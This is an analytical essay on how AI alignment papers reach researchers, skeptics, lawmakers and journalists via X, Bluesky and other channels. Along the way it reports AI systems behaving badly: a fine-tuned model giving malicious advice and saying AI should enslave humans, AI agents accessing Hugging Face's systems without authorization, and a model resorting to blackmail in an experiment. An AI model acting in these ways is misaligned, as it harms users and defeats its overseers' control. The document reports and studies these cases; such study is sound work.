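Counting accounts treats a bare repost the same as a paragraph of criticism. Atanasov and seven co-authors compared English-language posts from the same period that mention "science", and also analysed their wording. People on Bluesky wrote a little more as if to colleagues, and people on X a little more as if to the public.

Bluesky posts averaged 16 words per sentence, compared with 14.5 on X, and used slightly longer words. On a standard readability formula, Bluesky posts scored at a tenth-grade level and X posts at a ninth-grade level. Writers on Bluesky referred to themselves more often and hedged more, while those on X said "you" more often. The researchers could assign about three in ten posts to a discipline. Of those, 17.8% of X posts and 13.8% of Bluesky posts mentioned more than one discipline. The share about AI and computer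 science was nearly the same, at 13.5% on Bluesky and 12.6% on X.

All these differences are small. Even on the readability measure with the largest gap, a random Bluesky post would be harder to read than a random X post about 58% of the time. Posts that the study classed as "academic" were slightly more common on Bluesky, but they need not come from academics. The study put a post in this class if it scored above a set level on two readability formulas and contained more than five difficult words. The class could therefore include a long angry post about science funding and exclude a professor's plain summary of a paper. The density of scientific terms did not differ between the networks.

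The search word is a bigger problem for machine learning. Few people who announce a paper on language models write "science" in the post, so the student's thread would probably not be in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss technical exchanges between specialists, which are the posts most likely to show whether colleagues are talking to each other.

Style is also a poor guide to a post's readership, which the study did not measure. A student's plainly written post on X may be read only by machine learning researchers, and a dense thread on Bluesky may reach a journalist. Finding out would require identifying the people who saw or answered the posts, which is much easier on Bluesky, where the record of replies and likes is public, than on X.

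## Reaching capabilities researchers and skeptics with alignment papers

An alignment paper announced only on X can reach much of the AI industry, but it may miss many people who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous. Whether announcing it on Bluesky too is worthwhile depends on whom the authors want to reach and how many of those people already read X.

### How much a second network adds

An author who posts on both X and Bluesky can reach the share of a group that reads X, plus the share that reads Bluesky, minus the share that reads both, since the sum would otherwise count those people twice.

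Nobody seems to have measured what share of capabilities researchers or skeptics read X or Bluesky, so the numbers here are invented. If 60% of capabilities researchers read X, 15% read Bluesky and 10% read both, an author who posts only on X can reach 60% of them, and adding Bluesky raises this to 60 + 15 − 10 = 65%. If 25% of skeptics read X, 50% read Bluesky and 15% read both, adding Bluesky raises the author's reach among skeptics from 25% to 60%. For an author who started on Bluesky, adding X would raise reach from 15% to 65% among capabilities researchers, but only from 50% to 60% among skeptics.

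An author could reach these people, but most of them will miss any particular post. Suppose each network shows the announcement to one in ten of its readers in each group.

| Invented example | Capabilities researchers | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable through X alone | 60% | 25% |
| Reachable through both networks | 65% | 60% |
| See the post if it is only on X | 6% | 2.5% |
| See the post if it is on both | 7.4% | 7.4% |

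Posting on Bluesky as well as X increases the number of capabilities researchers who could see the post by only 8%, but the number who do see it by 23%. The second figure is larger because few people see any single post, so those who read both networks get a second chance to see it. The calculation assumes that seeing the post on one network is independent of seeing it on the other. Someone who reads every alignment thread on X will probably also find the one on Bluesky, so the actual gain would be smaller.

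### Seeing a paper and being persuaded by it

People who see a post may still ignore the paper. In the Twitter experiment, tweets by leading science communicators raised papers' Altmetric scores by 81%, as Greenwood and Garg note, but did not significantly increase citations. Citations measure persuasion imperfectly, since people also cite work they reject. But citations would probably have risen if the tweets had changed what many scientists worked on.

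Many AI researchers also lack the background to follow an alignment paper. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people in AI, most of them academics. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors) and 63% for instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation). Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of instrumental convergence as 21%, but the survey's table shows that 37% knew at least a little about it.

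The people least familiar with these ideas were the least worried about catastrophe. Field concludes that advocates of AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts. That might help, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who find the risks far-fetched have little reason to learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which they had presumably joined because they were already worried. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and those who ignored the invitation may have been even less interested in safety than those who took part.

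How authors write a paper may matter more than where they announce it. Field cites Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with about 100 AI researchers, who preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical arguments.

### Two papers and the replies to them

The paths of two recent papers show how this works, though two cases are weak evidence of how alignment papers typically spread.

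In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on additional data) to write insecure code without telling the user. The model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. For example, it sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class.

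Owain Evans, the senior author, announced the paper in a thread on X. The researchers also posted it on the forum LessWrong, where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Willison (2025), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted the abstract on 25 February.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the replies on X in *On Emergent Misalignment*, and they came from people with very different views of AI. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, was surprised by how far the effect spread from bad code but not by the general result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, thought the result was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are linked. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about uses of AI, found the paper astonishing.

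Several people said the result was obvious. Evans had prepared for this objection. Before publication, the team had asked researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result on a long list that included the real ones, and the researchers rated the real results highly surprising. But the survey measured what AI safety researchers expected, so it is little evidence of what a capabilities researcher or a skeptic would have predicted. The person Evans was answering called the reply fair but still disagreed.

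In another reply, Colin Fraser, a data scientist who often criticizes claims about chatbots, suggested that the fine-tuning had simply reversed OpenAI's earlier safety training, and proposed repeating the experiment on a model without that training. In April, Evans reported in a talk, also called *Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect appeared even in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences. This counts against the simplest form of Fraser's explanation. It is unclear whether the reply prompted the experiment, since Mowshowitz had suggested the same test and the team may well have planned it already.

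Company researchers also responded with their own studies. OpenAI published follow-up research in June 2025. In polepole's forum thread about it, *Understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, one user objected that a model trained to produce harmful output was only generalizing, as language models are supposed to do, and that "misalignment" was the wrong word. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) examined why the bad behaviour spreads so readily. Their group included Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models. These responses show that the paper reached the companies, but they are weaker evidence that it reached the researchers who make models more capable, because much of the work seems to have come from people who study safety or interpretability.

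Technical criticism appeared on LessWrong too. *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model fine-tuned on several ordinary, harmless datasets also counted as misaligned under the original paper's method. This objection is more serious than most of those on X, and it required someone to train models and read their answers by hand.

There seems to be no comparable collection of replies from Bluesky. Mowshowitz gathers reactions mainly from X and follows many people who think about AI risk, so his collection can't show that Bluesky ignored the paper. Alignment papers do circulate there. For example, the alignment researcher Gasteiger (2025) posted monthly lists of notable safety papers with links to a newsletter. But a passing skeptic finds less to argue with in a list of topics than in a thread about one startling result.

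*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticizes the plan of having AI agents do more and more of the research needed to align superhuman AI. Much of this research involves tasks that have no clear standards of success and that humans often misjudge in systematic ways. The agents' work would therefore contain errors that nobody noticed. Even correct results could add up to an overconfident safety assessment, and developers might release a dangerous system although none of the agents had tried to deceive them.

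The paper appeared as a preprint and on the institute's website, and Bowkis and colleagues posted a summary on LessWrong on 14 May 2026. A podcast then released an audio version. It covers only posts that the forum's editors select or that get at least 125 points from readers, so the summary must have done well there. Replies from prominent capabilities researchers or skeptics are much harder to find than they are for *Emergent Misalignment*.

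The paper may still have reached its audience, since the people planning to automate alignment research mostly work at AI companies and research institutes, and many of them read LessWrong anyway. Its careful argument about research errors is also less vivid than a chatbot that says it wants to enslave humanity, which makes it harder to share on any network. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that an experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail was meant to be "visceral enough to land with people".

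### Three kinds of skeptic

People doubt alignment papers for different reasons, and those who share a reason tend to gather in the same places. Many skeptics in industry, who mostly use X, expect AI to bring large benefits and to stay under control. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed more than academics did that catastrophic risks are overstated (averaging 3.57 vs. 3.27 on a five-point scale) and that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own (3.50 vs. 3.09). But they agreed less that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 vs. 2.29). Someone with these views might well be interested in an experiment showing that a commercial model misbehaves. Only 14 to 18 of the respondents worked in industry, though, so these differences are very uncertain.

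Both X and Bluesky have academics who doubt that AI systems are as capable as their makers believe. Academics in the survey were more inclined than people in industry to think that human-level AI was too far away to worry about (3.18 compared with 2.93). Both groups doubted that existing methods could produce it. Field published the survey in February 2025, and these answers have probably changed more than the others because AI has improved so much since then. A demonstration of what models can now do might persuade these skeptics more than another argument about risk.

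Critics who put present harms first are harder to persuade with experiments. They can accept that a model deceives its users in a test and still think that money and attention should go to helping people AI already harms. Some of the best-known critics of the industry post mainly on Bluesky or Mastodon, but others are on X. Authors who want to interest these critics could stress what a result means for current products. For example, *Emergent Misalignment* suggests that a company could make its chatbot dangerous by carelessly fine-tuning it for an unrelated task.

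Some advocates of AI safety attribute skepticism to unfamiliarity with safety research. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by Roman Yampolskiy, includes a category of "wrong experts", who know a lot about building AI but have not studied its safety. Field's results partly support this explanation, since many respondents knew little of the safety literature. But calling skeptics this assumes they would agree if they read more, and a machine learning professor is unlikely to keep reading a paper that opens by questioning their competence.

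### The older divide between AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers who study catastrophic risks usually call their field AI safety, while those who study accountability and present harms such as bias usually call theirs AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often the two groups write papers together. They used keyword searches and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 relevant ones. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

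Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked those who had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Researchers in the two fields were also further apart in the network than chance would predict. Five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

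The divide is therefore real, but Roytburg and Miller's description of it as "deeply insular" seems too strong. Just over half of the authors in the network had a mixed record, and it is unclear how their collaborations count towards the 83.1% figure. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But this share was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of it comes from how a few prolific authors connect any research network.

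Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments behind the separation. Ethics researchers object that focusing on unlikely catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to guide changes to a model. Neither argument depends on which social network people read, so having everyone read the same one would not be enough to settle them.

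The divide also seems to be older than the move to Bluesky. The data begin in 2020, two years before Musk bought Twitter, but the study combines all the years, so it cannot show whether the gap has widened since. Before the migration, researchers had also split over what language models could do. *Mo Putera's Shortform* quotes language researchers who remember having to say whether they were for or against large language models even before ChatGPT's release, which came about a month after the sale of Twitter.

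Co-authorship is a strict measure, since people can read and argue with each other for years without writing a paper together. No study seems to have measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers follow each other on X or Bluesky. Roytburg and Miller chose not to study citations because people cite papers for many reasons.

### Whether other channels make up for the split

Alignment papers also reach people outside social networks. Betley and colleagues presented *Emergent Misalignment* at ICML in 2025, where researchers from all areas of machine learning could see it. A long 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, explained it to listeners who might never read a thread. Evans and various co-authors have posted later papers on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research.

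For capabilities researchers, these channels probably make up for most of what was lost in the split. Many of them work at the same companies as alignment researchers and attend the same conferences, and most of the industry stayed on X. Senior people also meet at events like The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley that Newton describes as bringing together executives from leading AI companies, heads of nonprofits, government officials and a few journalists. In October 2026, several speakers there argued that the world may need to limit how intelligent AI systems can become. The conference's rules kept Newton from naming them, so people who weren't there could learn what was argued without knowing whom to respond to.

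Not everyone read alignment papers even when the whole field was on Twitter. In 2021, for instance, ICML reviewers had seen only about 8% of their assigned preprints before reviewing them. Most interested specialists were unaware of a typical paper before the split, so the split can explain only part of the problem today.

Other channels reach skeptics less well. People who read LessWrong mostly take AI risk seriously already, or at least enjoy debating it. Ethics researchers attend some of the same large conferences as safety researchers but seldom write with them, so sharing a venue is not enough to bring the two groups together. The split may have reduced chance contact, as when an ethics researcher finds an alignment paper through a colleague's criticism of it. Many such encounters on Twitter were probably quarrels that changed nobody's mind, but so are some encounters at conferences.

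The split therefore probably does little harm to discussion between alignment and capabilities researchers, and somewhat more to discussion with academics and critics who have stopped reading X. A better test would compare how often skeptical researchers cited alignment papers before and after moving to Bluesky, and do the same for similar researchers who stayed on X. It would still miss people who argue about papers without citing them.

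### Posting in several places

Announcing a paper on both X and Bluesky takes little work. An author can copy the thread by hand or use a commercial tool such as OpenTweet, which offers posting to X, Bluesky and LinkedIn with a single request.

Posting on X by hand is free, but posting with software through X's official interface is not. In July 2026, X charged 1.5 cents for each automated post and 20 cents for one that contained a link. A five-post thread with one link would cost 26 cents. A laboratory that announced 100 papers a year this way would pay $26, which is too little to be a reason to stay off either network.

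The charge matters more to accounts that post every new paper in a field. At these prices, posting 300 links a day would cost $60 a day, or almost $22,000 a year. Studying X has also become expensive. Reading a post through the official interface cost half a cent in July, and in November X limited its standard plan to 3 million posts a month. Reading that many at the July price would cost $15,000. Bluesky's data are free, which may be one reason so many recent studies of academics on social media cover Bluesky.

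Some people also object to cross-posting on principle. Reece considered letting Micro.blog users cross-post to X, but shelved the plan in 2026 after negative feedback. By October, with more writers returning to X, he regretted the decision. An alignment researcher faces less of this pressure than a company with paying customers, but some Bluesky followers may still resent any sign of loyalty to X.

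Most of the work comes after the announcement, when the author answers questions. Suppose a thread receives 30 serious questions on X and 10 on Bluesky, and each takes five minutes to answer. With these numbers, which are also invented, answering the Bluesky questions would take 50 minutes. Some questions will appear on both networks, so the author can reuse answers. The Bluesky replies may also include more hostility to AI in general, which takes time to read even if the author doesn't respond.

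Authors who don't have time to answer questions on both networks can still post a link on the second, which is enough for people who only want to know that the paper exists. A link is less useful for persuading skeptics, who are likely to have objections and want a reply. A team can divide the work. *Emergent Misalignment* had eight authors, so one could have answered questions on X and another on Bluesky, while a student with a single-author paper would have to do both. To reach capabilities researchers, the student should probably answer on X first. Bluesky may be a better use of time for reaching academics and critics of the industry, even if the thread there gets fewer views.

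## Reaching policymakers and journalists

Legislators and officials seldom find alignment papers themselves. Aides, journalists and expert witnesses choose and explain research for them, and some of these people hardly depend on social networks. The clearest recent evidence comes from the United States in the autumn of 2026, when Congress was reacting to a run of alarming news about AI.

### How a finding gets to a legislator

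Researchers can reach policymakers most directly through a post that a legislator or an aide happens to see. Members of Congress also write on X themselves. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes their reactions to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called on X for a special session on AI, and Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont stated their positions there. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote on X that Washington needed to "wake up".

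None of them necessarily first heard of Coxon on X. The Associated Press published a story the next day, and local outlets carried it, including MPR News as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Reporters also tend to look for reactions on X, so their stories probably make it seem more central than it is. Senator Ted Cruz reacted on a television talk show, and President Trump posted on Truth Social. Counting legislators' accounts on each network would not show where their offices get information either, because an account shows where an office publishes, and aides may read something else before they write a memo.

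Journalists can bring concerns to legislators who don't follow any AI researchers. In November 2026, Axios reported on safety alarms inside the leading AI companies. Senior Democrats then demanded new restrictions, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Specialist newsletters have fewer readers than news sites, but a larger share of those readers may work on AI policy.

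Briefings depend more on whom an office knows or trusts. The day after Coxon's post, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Sanders would hold a briefing on AI for senators of both parties. In *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Stan (2026) names the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face. Senators could hear from all three without using social media.

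Witnesses at hearings can also pass on what other researchers have written. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a small research nonprofit, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In his testimony, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he quoted a statement on AI risk by Dan Selsam, a capabilities researcher at OpenAI. He also warned that if AI systems take over AI research, people will rely on explanations written by AI to understand what is happening. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a similar problem in their paper on automated alignment, so the senators heard a version of its argument even if no one in the room had read it.

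All of these routes compete for aides' attention. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender anonymously that having staff learn extensively about AI "would be a waste" if a special committee could do it instead. An office with that view is unlikely to read a preprint, however well its authors publicize it.

The UK AI Security Institute, where Bowkis and colleagues work, is part of the British government, so its staff can brief officials whether or not their papers do well online. In the European Union, the AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the European Commission's AI Office to risks from general-purpose models. A researcher who wants to influence British or EU policy may gain more from knowing people in these bodies than from a popular thread.

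### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation in a seven-post thread on X on 8 September 2026. He was a capabilities researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Solender, he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left.

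Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, put Coxon's first post at 159 million views two days later. By 13 September it had 169 million. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) calculates that this was 28 times as many as Jan Leike got for resigning as a head of alignment research at OpenAI in 2024, which implies about 6 million for Leike. X counts repeat views by the same person, and many people scroll past a post without reading it, so Coxon had far fewer than 159 million readers. Even so, it would take about 18,000 of EFF's average posts on X in 2025 to match the post's views.

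Anthropic's own staff helped the story spread. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His reply drew another 41 million views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Hubinger had given similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk. In February 2026 another safety researcher had left Anthropic, distressed about the pace of progress, and caused only what Newton calls a minor stir. Coxon's post did not make much of an impression at first on Newton either, who covers these companies.

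He thinks the public had become more willing to listen. In July, OpenAI's agents had accessed Hugging Face's systems without authorization, and in the days before Coxon posted, OpenAI had published warnings of its own. Anthropic was also worth $965 billion by then and was preparing to go public. This explanation is plausible, but luck probably mattered too, since a few posts on any network spread very widely for reasons people can only guess at afterwards.

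### The official response

Within three days of the post, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Coxon's effect beyond these statements is harder to judge because the Hugging Face attack was already worrying many of the same people.

| Date in 2026 | What officials did or planned | Link to Coxon's post |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Luna called for a special session of Congress | Probably strong: she wrote the day after |
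| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI became public | Weak: it concerned the Hugging Face attack |
| 15 September | Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to assess AI systems | Weak: they cited hacking by AI agents |
| 16 September | Sanders planned his private briefing for this date | Unclear: he may have been arranging it already |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents | Weak: it centred on the Hugging Face attack |
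| 5 October | The New York City Council planned a hearing on AI | Strong: its speaker asked Coxon to testify |

The clearest official consequence was an invitation to testify before the New York City Council. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had invited Coxon and that he planned to testify. Her office had got Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to agree to send representatives by warning that it could subpoena them. A city has limited power over companies that operate worldwide, but the council was considering bills to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay and to let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers in some circumstances.

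Mike Johnson, who helps decide what comes to a vote as Speaker of the House, said Congress should not smother innovation and gave no sign of acting before a six-week recess. Trump said he had no concerns about human extinction, and then called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that warnings about AI had renewed interest in existing bills, including one that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also announced a bill that month to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

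Around the end of September, the heads of AI companies signed what they and the White House called a "morally binding" safety accord. Newton does not connect the accord to Coxon in his reporting. At The Curve conference, he got the impression that speakers thought nothing proposed so far was enough.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with much more influence. It reports that Senators Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune agreed on a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. Cruz did refer to legislation on catastrophic risks that week, but Solender's two articles on Congress's response mention no such bill. The News International published its account four days after Coxon's post. Senators rarely agree on a bill that quickly, so if the bill exists, work on it probably began before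 the post.

### Why a paper is different

Coxon's thread is poor evidence of how widely an alignment paper could spread. Readers only had to know who he was, where he had worked and what he feared, and a legislator could reply in a sentence. After reading *Emergent Misalignment*, the legislator would need someone to explain what fine-tuning is, whether the result applies to products people use, and what a law could do about it. Coxon's resignation also suggested that he believed his warning enough to give up his job over it, and the paper had no equivalent.

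But a warning gives officials little to check. The anonymous committee Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. A careful experiment, if an aide had time to explain it, might persuade someone like that more than another resignation.

The Senate's response suggests that incidents can influence lawmakers more than warnings or papers do. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that hacking by groups of AI agents had removed lingering doubts about the damage such agents could do. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley argued at the hearing on 30 September that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. Lawmakers are already used to discussing break-ins and who should pay for them. They are probably more likely to listen to an alignment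 researcher whose results help explain such an incident than to one whose results concern future systems, even if the second researcher's paper is more important.

A warning that AI could kill everyone can still lead people to alignment papers indirectly. Legislators who read it want to know whether it is true, and the people they ask may turn to alignment research. This effect would be hard to detect, since an aide's memo or a witness's answer need not name the papers it draws on.

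### Casey Newton's return to X

Newton, who writes Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, announced his return to X on 6 October 2026, at the end of a column about The Curve. He had stopped posting there about three years earlier in protest at Musk's conduct, including harassment of former employees, support for antisemitic conspiracy theories, unfair treatment of journalists and the dismantling of content moderation. He wrote that he left mostly because he couldn't stand the thought of being there.

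Newton explained that he had exhausted the alternatives and that a boycott had become "both more costly and less effective" as the stakes of the AI debate rose (quoted in Tinworth, 2026, *Cuttings*). He did not claim that X had improved. He still thought anyone who could avoid posting there should do so, and promised to follow the AI community if it moved elsewhere.

Newton's main reason was to influence policy. He expected the next year to be decisive for AI regulation and safety, and he expected people in AI products and policy to stay on X. In a passage that Reece quotes, he wrote that trying to influence the policy debate without X or Substack, a newsletter service, felt like "fighting with both hands tied behind my back". He had left both platforms, which he now considered the most useful. He left Substack because it tolerated white supremacists.

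Newton's account is good evidence of where people in AI policy talk, because he disliked the answer. He also spends a lot of time with people in the field, though that could lead him to overrate the conversations he was missing. His fiancé works at Anthropic, as he discloses in his columns. Mathew Ingram, another journalist whom Tinworth quotes, similarly found that Altman, Amodei and some leading Google DeepMind scientists post on X, as do several prominent skeptics, often at length and as events unfold.

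Newton's argument is weaker on what posting achieves. Reporters can read X without posting, so the presence of sources there justifies having an account but not posting from it. He also gave no example of a policymaker who missed one of his arguments because he was not on X. A week later, the subtitle of Newton (2026), *X's reverse eternal September*, compared X to a clubhouse that had replaced a global town square. If that comparison is right, posting on X is useful for arguing with the people there, but it may never reach officials who get their information elsewhere.

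X had its own interest in writers returning. Sources' *x wants its haters back* reports that in October 2025 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, told writers that coming back could be "the biggest arbitrage opportunity of your career".

### Karl Bode's objection

Bode, a technology writer, considers Newton's explanation a rationalization. He calls X a right-wing propaganda site and thinks Newton understates Musk's racism and political activity by describing his quarrel with X as "disagreements with management". He says journalists can report well on AI without posting there. In his view, Newton really wants a larger audience and finds AI enthusiasts on X receptive to his work. Bode accepts that journalists who refuse to post on X may lose some readers, and he respects those who refuse anyway.

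He may be right about Newton's motives. Siegler, who is friendlier to X, also thinks Newton returned to X for business reasons. But Newton could have commercial reasons and still be right that AI policy people are there.

Bode, citing the trade publication Press Gazette, adds that Bluesky often sends more traffic to news stories than X does. This weakens the case for returning to X to get clicks. It matters less to Newton's argument about policy, because more ordinary readers from Bluesky would not replace a reply from an aide drafting a bill.

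Bode argues more convincingly that posting on X affects other people. He mentions a study in which two months of new Twitter use moved people's politics to the right. If that is correct, a journalist whose posts draw readers to X exposes them to this influence, whatever the posts are about. Tenbarge (2026), in *I'm Still Glad I Quit Twitter*, reports seeing colleagues influenced this way. Newton doesn't really answer this point. He says his boycott had become less effective, which is a reason to doubt that one writer's absence hurts X, but his posts there could still do harm.

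The two writers agree on much of the case against X but disagree about whether access to AI policy people justifies the support that a well-known journalist gives the site by posting there. Neither offers a measurement that would settle this, such as how many congressional aides read Newton's posts on X but not his newsletter.

The answer may also depend on what a journalist covers. Tenbarge, who writes about culture, media and politics, quit posting on X after the 2024 election and is even happier about it two years later. Her sources are less concentrated on X than Newton's. Alignment researchers are in a position closer to Newton's, but those who share Bode's view of X can still talk to reporters, brief aides or help a witness prepare. They would mostly lose the daily argument with people in AI policy, where an objection to a paper can be answered before a legislator adopts it.
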